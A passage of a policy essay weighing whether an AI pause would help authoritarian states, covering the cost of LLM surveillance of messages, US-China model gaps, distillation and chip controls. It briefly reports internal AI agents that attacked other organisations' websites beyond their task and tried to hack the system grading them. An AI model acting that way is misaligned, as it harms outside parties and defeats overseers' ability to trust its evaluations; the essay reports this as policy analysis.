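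OpenAI can close an account or train ChatGPT to refuse more often, but a developer can't do either to a model that a police force runs on its own computers.

### What it costs to read a city's messages

Unlike a keyword filter, a language model can follow a conversation, work out what people mean and write a summary. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026, can do this. Anyone can download it and use it commercially (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). An earlier, smaller model in the series was a 160-gigabyte download (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*), so it would fit on an ordinary external drive.

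Companies charge for these models by the token, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines as the smallest unit of text the model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Outside peak hours, V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 per million tokens it reads and $0.60 per million it writes.

How much it would have to read in a city of one million people depends on how many messages each person sends. In *A Study of WhatsApp Usage Patterns and Prediction Models without Message Content* (Rosenfeld, Sina and colleagues, 2018), a small, young sample of 111 students sent an average of 38 WhatsApp messages a day, with about six words in each. The Outlier (2024) reports about 100 billion messages a day across WhatsApp's 2 billion users, or 50 each. The message count comes from a 2020 earnings call, which NDTV reported, and it may now be too low. Mark Zuckerberg said in October, on Meta's *Third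 Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), that messaging on WhatsApp was at an all-time high.

Some messages are much longer than the students' average. *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), a study of public WhatsApp groups in the Venezuelan refugee crisis, found that three-quarters of messages had 16 words or fewer, but 5 per cent had more than 100. Fifty messages per person and 30 tokens per message, including the sender's name and the time, are reasonable round figures. The city then produces 50 million messages, or 1.5 billion tokens, a day. Suppose the model also writes a 100-token note on each resident every day. The daily cost in dollars is the number of residents multiplied by the cost of reading and writing for each one:

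$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{(50 \times 30 \times 0.15) + (100 \times 0.60)}{1{,}000{,}000} = 285$$

That comes to about $104,000 a year, or roughly ten cents per resident. If a human reader needed five seconds per message, the same job would take about 8,700 people working eight-hour shifts every day. The result doesn't depend much on the exact assumptions:

| Change to the example | Daily cost |
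|---|---|
| None | $285 |
| Peak-hour prices, which are double | $570 |
| 1,000 tokens written per resident, which leaves room for the model to reason first | $825 |
| 300 tokens per message | $2,310 |
| The price of Claude Opus 5, a US model ($5 per million tokens read, $25 written) | $10,000 |

Under the original assumptions, the cost for a country of 1.4 billion people would be about $146 million a year. DeepSeek's price only roughly indicates what a government would spend if it ran the model on its own chips, because it would pay for hardware and electricity instead. The estimate also leaves out pictures, voice notes, storage and the staff who would follow up on the results.

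The model can process a million tokens at once, which at this rate is almost two years of one resident's messages. Coded language and false alarms would still limit what the police could do with its summaries.

The larger obstacle is getting hold of the messages. WhatsApp encrypts them so that only the sender and recipient can read them, whereas the company behind WeChat can read and delete what its users send. A government with access to servers like WeChat's could afford to have a model read everything, but a government without that access would gain little from a better model.

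Governments also hold a lot of text that they collected lawfully but never had the staff to read, and until recently the cost of reading it protected most of the people in those files. The US Treasury's financial crime agency receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. If an average report has 2,000 tokens, V4.1-Flash could read a year's worth for about $1,200.

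A pause starting now would leave all of this in place. Even DeepSeek could not withdraw V4.1-Flash, because 31 companies were offering it on their own servers by October 2026, according to the price tracker *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

### What a delay would be worth

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, government and private sector within 20 years. If he is right, and if the work requires more capable models than today's, a pause would delay the point at which a ruler could govern without much human cooperation.

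A pause would probably not delay every step towards that point. A drone that fires on a crowd may need only a small specialised model, which a pause on large general-purpose models might not cover. Offices also take years to adopt new software, so officials could keep automating paperwork during a pause until they reached the limits of current models. Nobody knows how many jobs that would eliminate.

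A delay is valuable partly because rulers may lose power before it ends. If a ruler has a 5 per cent chance of losing power each year, the chance that he loses it during a five-year pause is about 23 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent during a six-month pause. His successor may be no better. If the ruler spends the five years installing cameras and joining up databases, and this cuts his annual risk to 3 per cent, the chance that he loses power during the pause drops to 14 per cent.

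A pause could also give legislatures time to decide who may command autonomous weapons, or to require tests for hidden loyalties in models that governments use. But this helps only where someone can pass and enforce such laws. An established dictatorship has no independent parliament to use the time, while its police can use it to work on the tools they already have. Once the police have every message flowing into one system, they can quickly replace the model that reads the messages with a newer one. A pause in which democracies passed no laws could therefore end with authoritarian governments better prepared to use the next generation of models.

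### Costs can fall while capability stands still

Using AI to watch people continuously is still much more expensive than using it to read their messages. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights organisation, estimates that having an AI model analyse video costs roughly 10 cents an hour. A city with 10,000 cameras would therefore spend $24,000 a day, more than eighty times the cost of reading the messages in the example. Police can already afford to analyse footage from selected cameras, since covering 1,000 cameras around a protest for five hours would cost about $500. If the price fell by 99 per cent, they could analyse every camera all day for $240, using a model no more intelligent than today's.

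Patel made a similar calculation for the whole United States. According to a summary of his essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), processing one frame every ten seconds from 100 million cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. He expects the cost of a given capability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce this to $300 million a year after two years.

Recent prices are better evidence for the direction of that forecast than for its speed. The price of reading text with V4.1-Flash is about a third lower than with the model it replaced, which DeepSeek (2026) credits to a more efficient design. The model uses only 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters at a time to process what it reads. OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models by 80 per cent in the summer of 2026, according to the newsletter article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. In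 October, the cheapest company hosting V4.1-Flash charged under $0.02 per million tokens read. At that price, Patel's $30 billion would fall to between $5 billion and $6 billion.

Prices can also rise. Rai (2026) reports in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that in August DeepSeek raised its peak price for text written by V4-Flash from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate its resources more reasonably, which suggests that demand was straining its supply of chips.

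A pause might relieve that strain, because companies could use their training chips to run existing models and have their engineers make those models cheaper. But it might also discourage investors from paying for new chips, so the net effect on prices is hard to predict. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have allowed cheaper models. Even if every laboratory had complied for years, surveillance with models at GPT-4's level would probably have become affordable.

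### Limits on sale and use

Stopping development determines which models exist. Limits on spread, such as export bans or a company's decision not to publish a model's parameters, determine who can obtain a model, a camera system or the chips to run them. Limits on use, such as a rule that police need a warrant to read messages, determine what someone may do with a tool they already have.

| | Stopping development | Limiting spread | Limiting use |
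|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition and keyword filters | No effect | Can deny equipment to governments that import it | Can restrain police where courts are independent |
| Reading everyone's messages | No effect on downloaded models | Too late for those models, though not for chips | Can keep the messages themselves out of reach |
| Replacing soldiers and officials | Could delay it | Can keep some weapons and chips from some buyers | Can require human command of armed force |

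Sales are a practical place to intervene because most of the systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies* came from private vendors or from partnerships with them. Carrozza and colleagues want democratic governments and international organisations to set clearer rules on where facial recognition and similar tools are allowed. They also point out that firms selling surveillance systems to authoritarian governments do business in democratic markets, which gives democracies some influence over them. If one country banned sales, buyers would still have many other suppliers, because China and the United States, the two largest exporters, together made fewer than a third of the recorded sales.

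Export controls on chips would matter more for video than for text. They could make it expensive to analyse footage from every camera in a country, but they are unlikely to stop a city from getting enough computing power for a job that costs $285 a day. Encryption and strict rules on access protect messages better, because they work however cheap or capable the model is. Rules written for human investigators may also need tightening, because a law that lets an agency collect millions of reports has very different consequences once the agency can read them all.

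Rules about how a system may be used are easy to ignore if they depend on its users' goodwill. For example, some American police officers gave vague reasons for their number-plate searches. *From Democracies to Autocracies* therefore advises developers to assume that governments will repurpose public systems, and to build in technical safeguards from the start.

None of these limits would do much to protect people in Xinjiang, where the government makes the rules and Chinese companies supply the equipment. A pause wouldn't protect them from existing tools either. Legal limits are most useful in democracies, and export limits in countries that must import surveillance systems. Patel doubts that restraint by AI companies can protect even a democracy. He argues that if the three leading laboratories refused to help with mass surveillance, open models would still match their current abilities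 by 2027 or 2028, and the government could choose a more willing supplier. A law forbidding such surveillance by the government would apply whichever supplier the government chose.

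## The argument that a pause helps the least scrupulous

Patel's point about willing suppliers also applies to development. If careful developers stop building more capable models, careless or authoritarian ones may build them instead. This argument has five premises:

1. The more scrupulous developers and governments would obey a pause.
2. Others would continue.
3. Those others would catch up or overtake.
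4. Their lead would give them dangerous power.
5. The resulting harm would be greater than the harm the pause prevents.

The argument needs all five premises. Someone can believe that China would carry on and still support a pause if they expect Chinese developers to stay behind or doubt that better models would let China dominate anyone. The second and third premises depend largely on chips, copying and what Chinese leaders want, while the other three depend more on how people judge the developers and the dangers.

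### Companies, countries and secret laboratories

One version of the argument is about companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. That is a good objection to a pause by a single company but a poor one to a national moratorium, which would bind careful and careless companies alike.

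A second version is about countries. Amodei wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". No national law can solve that problem, so the democracies would need either an agreement with those countries or some way to hold them back.

A third version of the argument holds that a ban would drive development underground. Opponents of a pause argued in the 2023 online debate that illegal laboratories would appear inside the pausing countries and rent chips abroad, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for developers in countries without a ban. The first premise is then true almost by definition, since only people willing to break the law would carry on. But a secret laboratory would find it harder to catch up, because it could not openly raise billions of dollars and would have to hide an enormous number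 of chips. Hiding them would get easier over time. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a laboratory could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause.

### From a Senate hearing to Scott Bessent

Witnesses made this argument to the US Senate within a month of the 2023 open letter. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told an Armed Services subcommittee that negotiating a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible", Fox News reported. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir said that a pause would help China, which was already requiring generative models to display socialist characteristics, and that it would be a serious problem if such models became the world's standard. Josh Lospinoso of Shift5 also feared that the United States would give up its leadership on ethics and norms. Sankar and Lospinoso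 both had a commercial interest in the matter, because their companies sell technology to the US military.

These witnesses feared most that China would set the standards for everyone else's AI. The fear has some basis, since Chinese open-weight models retain some political censorship even when an American company hosts them. By 2026 the feared harm was much larger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese developers with a lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

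Amodei's views on slowing down have changed more than his views on China. In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, both would have good reason to keep going unless there was very strong evidence of danger. In January 2026 he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he thought chip controls could give democracies some time to be careful. By September he was arguing that democracies had to slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

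In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and partly because he expects AI to bring great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has put the argument more bluntly. In June 2026 he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

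Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that China would not join one. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a US think tank report, points out that Chinese cooperation could therefore change the American position, though it might not. In November Bessent still expected the two countries to compete. But he also said they had to work together to reduce risks, and described a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a dialogue falls far short of an agreement to pause, but it is more than he seemed to think possible in September.

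### Are today's leaders more scrupulous?

A developer can be scrupulous about avoiding accidents and still sell to a repressive government. The argument against a pause usually assumes that American developers are better than Chinese ones on both counts.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, says that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for US models.

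However, these tests measure how well a model resists misuse by its users, so a developer can do well on them and still lose control of its own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' websites. At OpenAI, a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though this had nothing to do with their task. Amodei says the agents also tried to hack the system that was grading their work, and he describes the incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic, as similar but less severe.

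This shows that the most careful developer is not necessarily the safest one to have in front. It doesn't show that American developers are more careless, because their models are more capable and can therefore do more damage when something goes wrong, and Chinese laboratories may have had incidents they did not disclose. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese government probably worries less about its own laboratories than about an American one that rushes out a model under pressure from investors.

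It is also doubtful that scrupulous companies would obey a voluntary pause. No leading company stopped in 2023. After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. Both said they supported coordinated pacing, but neither began a formal pause. If even the companies that want to slow down won't do so alone, a voluntary pause is more likely to have no effect than to let a less scrupulous developer take the lead.

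The first premise is more plausible for a legal moratorium, because courts, journalists and employees in a democracy would make it hard for a large company to ignore one. American developers already face some restrictions that their Chinese rivals escape. Besides the June 2026 order that shut off Anthropic's two most advanced models, the US government had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its framework for frontier AI. (China's own rules for chatbots are strict, but mostly about politics.)

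Amodei also wants a careful company in front because he thinks it can improve the others. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that after a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in those practices. A company that paused and fell behind would lose some of this influence. But Amodei admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field, and only Anthropic's own account supports the claim that the benefit has outweighed this effect.

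Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed how fast everyone should go. This is a reason not to let any company decide when to stop or slow down, but it doesn't count against a moratorium imposed by law, and arguably makes one more attractive.

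### What a lead in models would give China

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, or training their own models on the American models' answers. The best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democracies use that time to fix weaknesses in their computer networks and set the rules for AI, and their lead discourages Chinese aggression.

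In the other version, the controls have stayed loose and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces, its hackers get into critical infrastructure around the world, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

The paper's introduction warns that China might overtake the United States, but in the detailed scenario Chinese models are still slightly worse. China gains ground by using its models more widely and selling them more cheaply. The scenario is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a pause gave China better models. It also suggests that having the best models may matter less than the argument against a pause requires. Anthropic calls model intelligence the most important part of the competition but accepts that faster adoption could make up for weaker models.

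Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he calls the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better robots or uses AI in more factories. He argues that a lead matters when it creates a specific gap that changes what one side can do to the other and that lasts long enough to use. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* is harsher, accusing Anthropic of being confident in beliefs that have no basis in fact and of refusing to consider evidence against them.

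Cyberattacks are the best reply to Bauschard because they come closest to the kind of gap he asks for. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic first released it only to selected partners, and with its help the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model even a few months before Anthropic, the Chinese government could have used the same bugs to break into other countries' systems before anyone fixed them. The harm would be serious but well short of domination, since the victims would eventually fix the bugs and might build a similar model themselves.

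The military case is less clear. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new capability, such as better control of drone swarms, within weeks. That might be true of a software update for drones an army already has. Building more drones takes factories, minerals, energy and trained people, as Bauschard points out, and a better model does not supply those quickly. But China already has a huge manufacturing industry, so it may be better placed than most countries to turn a lead in software into weapons.

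People who make this argument also tend to treat China's repression at home, such as the camps in Xinjiang, as evidence of what it would do abroad. But a government can be brutal to people in its power without threatening other countries, so the camps don't show that China would attack others if it had better AI. To judge the external threat, one would have to look at China's territorial claims, its past use of force and its military plans.

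Repression inside China matters because more than a billion people live there, but it depends on how good China's models are, and hardly at all on whether American models are better. Police who want to read everyone's messages can do it with a model a year behind the frontier. A Chinese lead would therefore be most dangerous to people outside China, and there is less evidence about how it would affect them than about repression inside China.

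An American lead may also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AI that could match people at most tasks, they might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Amodei, who thinks democracies need AI to counter autocracies, acknowledges that they could also turn it on their own citizens. A fair comparison has to weigh the dangers of a Chinese lead against these, because someone would still have powerful AI if China didn't lead.

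### When a pause does net harm

The fifth premise compares two dangers. A pause may make an authoritarian lead more likely, and it may make loss of control less likely by giving researchers more time. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. On this simple comparison, a pause does more harm than good if

$$\Delta A \times C_A > \Delta L \times C_L$$

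$\Delta A$ is how much the pause raises the chance of an authoritarian lead, and $C_A$ is how bad that lead would be. $\Delta L$ is how much the pause cuts the chance of loss of control, and $C_L$ is how bad that would be.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Chinese developers continue during a pause and, if they do, a 20 per cent chance that they take a lead they would not otherwise have had. The pause then raises the chance of an authoritarian lead by 10 percentage points. If such a lead would be half as bad as loss of control, the pause does more good than harm as long as it cuts the chance of loss of control by more than 5 points, for example from 20 per cent to below 15.

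These numbers are invented, and the result changes a lot with them. The table gives the cut, in percentage points, that a pause would need in order to break even:

| How bad an authoritarian lead is, compared with loss of control | Lead becomes 2 points more likely | 10 points | 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Half as bad | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Equally bad | 2 | 10 | 30 |

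Much of the disagreement about the fourth premise is about which row is right. Someone who thinks Chinese domination of the world would be as bad as loss of control, but that a lead in models would bring it about only half the time, should use the middle row if they ignore lesser harms. Someone who agrees with Bauschard that the step from a lead to domination is weak might use the top row, where even a small gain in safety justifies the pause.

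People also estimate the danger very differently. If the chance of loss of control is only 3 per cent, no pause can cut it by 5 points. If it is 40 per cent, a 5-point cut is modest and might take only a year or two of productive safety research. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, so his objection to a pause is mostly about the left side of the formula. He wants to slow down by no more than the American lead, which would keep $\Delta A$ close to zero.

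The case for a pause weakens if the country that takes the lead is also more careless. Suppose loss of control is 10 percentage points more likely when a Chinese developer leads. Since the pause makes such a lead 10 points more likely, it adds 1 point to the chance of loss of control (10 per cent of 10 points). The extra research time would then have to cut that chance by 6 points for the pause to break even. This is one reason evidence about Chinese safety practices matters, though it is incomplete.

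The formula also leaves out other effects of a pause. A pause would delay medical and economic benefits, but it might also give democracies time to stop their own leaders from using AI to seize power. Nobody has good estimates for any of these quantities, so the formula can't settle whether a particular pause is a good idea. It does show that proving China would continue is not enough to make a pause a bad idea.

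### If nobody could control it

Some people think that no developer, American or Chinese, could control AI far more capable than humans. They think it hardly matters who builds it first, because the builder would soon lose control of it. An authoritarian government can use AI to dominate other countries only if the AI does what the government wants.

In the example above, an authoritarian lead matters only if the leading state can control its AI. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected harm from making a Chinese lead more likely falls to a tenth, and the break-even cut falls from 5 points to 0.5. If control is impossible, the break-even cut is zero, and any reduction in the chance that someone builds such AI is worthwhile.

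Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that it will stay an obedient tool of the state. The accusation is not quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes mentions both possibilities. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run a greater risk of losing control, and worries about military domination if they keep it. His position is consistent as long as careful developers have a better chance of keeping control than careless ones. If they all have almost no chance, being careful or being first gains very little.

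But even this view does not justify a unilateral pause. If nobody can control the technology and other countries build it anyway, a US pause would only delay the disaster. The delay would still be valuable, since people would live longer and governments would have more time to reach an agreement. Those who hold this view have much more reason to want everyone to stop, though, which is why they tend to call for international bans. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if safe AI turned out to be impossible has the same limitation, because by his own argument in January, other companies would build the technology nearly as fast.

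## Whether rivals would continue, and how soon they would catch up

If American companies stopped building better models, Chinese developers could overtake them only if they continued for longer than the American lead. Most estimates from 2026 put that lead at four to nine months. Chinese officials have publicly rejected slowing down, but they were responding to an American proposal that would also have cut off China's supply of chips.

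### The lead in months

Estimates of the American lead usually measure how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines results from more than 50 tests into one score and adjusts for their difficulty. On this index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

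The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method with its own choice of tests, some of them unpublished. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how well GLM-5.2 could hack, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did the same for GLM-5.2's successor. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 used Epoch's index and one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to assess Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July.

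| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General tests (CAISI) | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | General tests (CAISI) | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's hacking index (Barry) | 6 to 7 |

Kimi K3's gap with the best American models depends heavily on the test. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, it ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. On 41 tasks that involved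 attacking the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the point where an attacker can run any code they choose, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

Similarly, GLM-5.2 matched the best American models on school mathematics contests but scored 42 per cent on an unpublished test of rewriting software in a different programming language, compared with 80 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Unpublished tests are probably a better guide to the real gap, because developers can train their models to do well on public ones.

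Reports from late 2026 seem to contradict one another about the AI gap between the US and China. In September, in the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile". In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

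Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found the best open-weight models about eight points behind the best closed ones on an index where top models score around 160. This gap is only 5 per cent, but it amounts to four months of progress.

The gap seems to have widened since the summer. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that by December the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on Artificial Analysis's index, up from four in January. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complicated tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, because the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

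All these figures leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too, but if they do so for less time, the real lead is longer than the public one. Six months is a reasonable working estimate of the lead in public models, though it could easily be off by three months either way.

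Someone planning a pause needs to estimate how long Chinese developers would take to match the best American model that exists when the pause begins. scaling01 estimated that matching Mythos Preview would take them between eight and a half and nine months from its release. This is longer than the backward-looking lag because Anthropic's models had been improving faster than the Chinese ones. The lag may have been shorter in hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says an American developer found in September that the newest Z.ai model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. The committee concluded that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

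### What safety rules and chip sales cost

Much of the American lead comes from compute. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. He then calculated how much American safety rules would shorten that lead.

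He started with two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, whose annual budgets he estimated at $5 million and $15 million. A large company might spend $25 million on similar work. Its next big model would probably cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the full cost closer to 1 per cent. The next set of rules that safety campaigners wanted, including outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 per cent. The United States could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, rather than ten times as large.

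To turn this into time, suppose that every tenfold advantage in compute is worth the same one to two years. If $R$ is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, then

$$\text{lead in months} = (12 \text{ to } 24) \times \log_{10} R$$

On this assumption, a drop from 10 to 9.8 costs the United States between three and six days.

Decisions about chips matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026:

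| Policy | US additions compared with China's | Lead this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls without smuggling | 31 times | 18 to 36 months |
| Export controls with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times | 12 to 24 months |
| Direct sales of advanced chips to China | about 2 times | 4 to 7 months |

The estimates in months are rough, because the projections cover new chips, not each country's total stock. Even so, a drop in the chip advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by about 80 times as much as the safety rules would. Alexander points out that some people who oppose safety rules because of China, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have also tried to loosen the chip controls.

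His estimate covers rules on testing and disclosure and doesn't apply to a pause. Companies can pay for extra testing with a small part of their budgets, but a month-long pause would delay their development by a month, however much money they have.

Chinese companies can also get around export controls. Alexander wrote that Chinese laboratories trained their models mainly on chips they had stockpiled before the controls and chips smuggled through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The US bureau responsible for stopping this had about $50 million a year to do so. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet, which requires no smuggling. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to act against both smuggling and this kind of remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

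Despite the leaks, Chinese companies remain short of compute. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American laboratory has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. Alexander says Chinese planners expect catching up in chipmaking to take about ten years. A pause of a few months would therefore not give China time to end the shortage, but a pause of ten years might.

### Copying the leader

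Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of one to two years, but most tests show a lead of less than nine months. One likely reason is that followers can learn from the leader by studying published research and open-weight models, or by distilling a rival's model (training their own on its answers).

Many companies distill their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly used false accounts to distill American ones. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a US think tank, collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through some 49,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the four, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. These are Anthropic's own counts, though the House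 Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations also found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to copy American models.

It is much less clear how far distillation explains Chinese progress. Anthropic attributed more than 28 million exchanges to Alibaba and about 3.4 million to Moonshot, yet Moonshot had the best Chinese model that summer. This is weak evidence that distillation alone doesn't determine which companies do well, because the counts cover different periods and only one American company. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made advances of their own and that test scores don't distinguish these from gains made by copying.

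Followers have another advantage, even if they never query Claude. Once a competitor has shown that a method works, they don't have to spend months and a lot of compute trying ones that fail. scaling01 lists this among the possible reasons Chinese scores had been rising faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since late 2025.

### What China has said and done

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September 2026. By Monday, China's commerce ministry had called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry called such warnings "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

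The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, printed the commerce ministry's reply with comments from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who writes about technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while also wanting to restrict its chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that talk of national security and the future of civilisation turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure".

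In Stan's account, none of the three discussed whether a halt binding both countries equally would be a good idea. Some Chinese scientists support such limits. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence.

Later in September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which could help stop one from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But the hotline doesn't limit what anyone may train or let either government inspect the other's laboratories.

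One reason to think China might slow down is its leaders' fear of instability. Their government screens chatbots for political content before release, and it has even more reason to worry about AI that nobody can control. The Guardian story that Leicht and Singer cite for the "fearmongering" remark also reports that China's spy chief warned of a threat to Communist Party rule. Singer thinks Beijing's position reflects its rivalry with the United States and may well change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

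In August Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was short, and once the parameters were public, anyone could remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. China's chatbot rules are also a poor guide to a pause, because they govern only what reaches the public. A laboratory could obey all of them and keep training more capable models in private.

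The argument that China would use a pause to catch up is based on its strategy. Alexander describes this as "fast follow", in which China accepts being a year or two behind in models, copies what it can, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A country with that strategy gains a lot when the leader pauses. The Chinese government is also paying for the effort. The House Homeland Security Committee says state investment funds and subsidised compute are keeping China's leading developers in business despite heavy losses, and that China's State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

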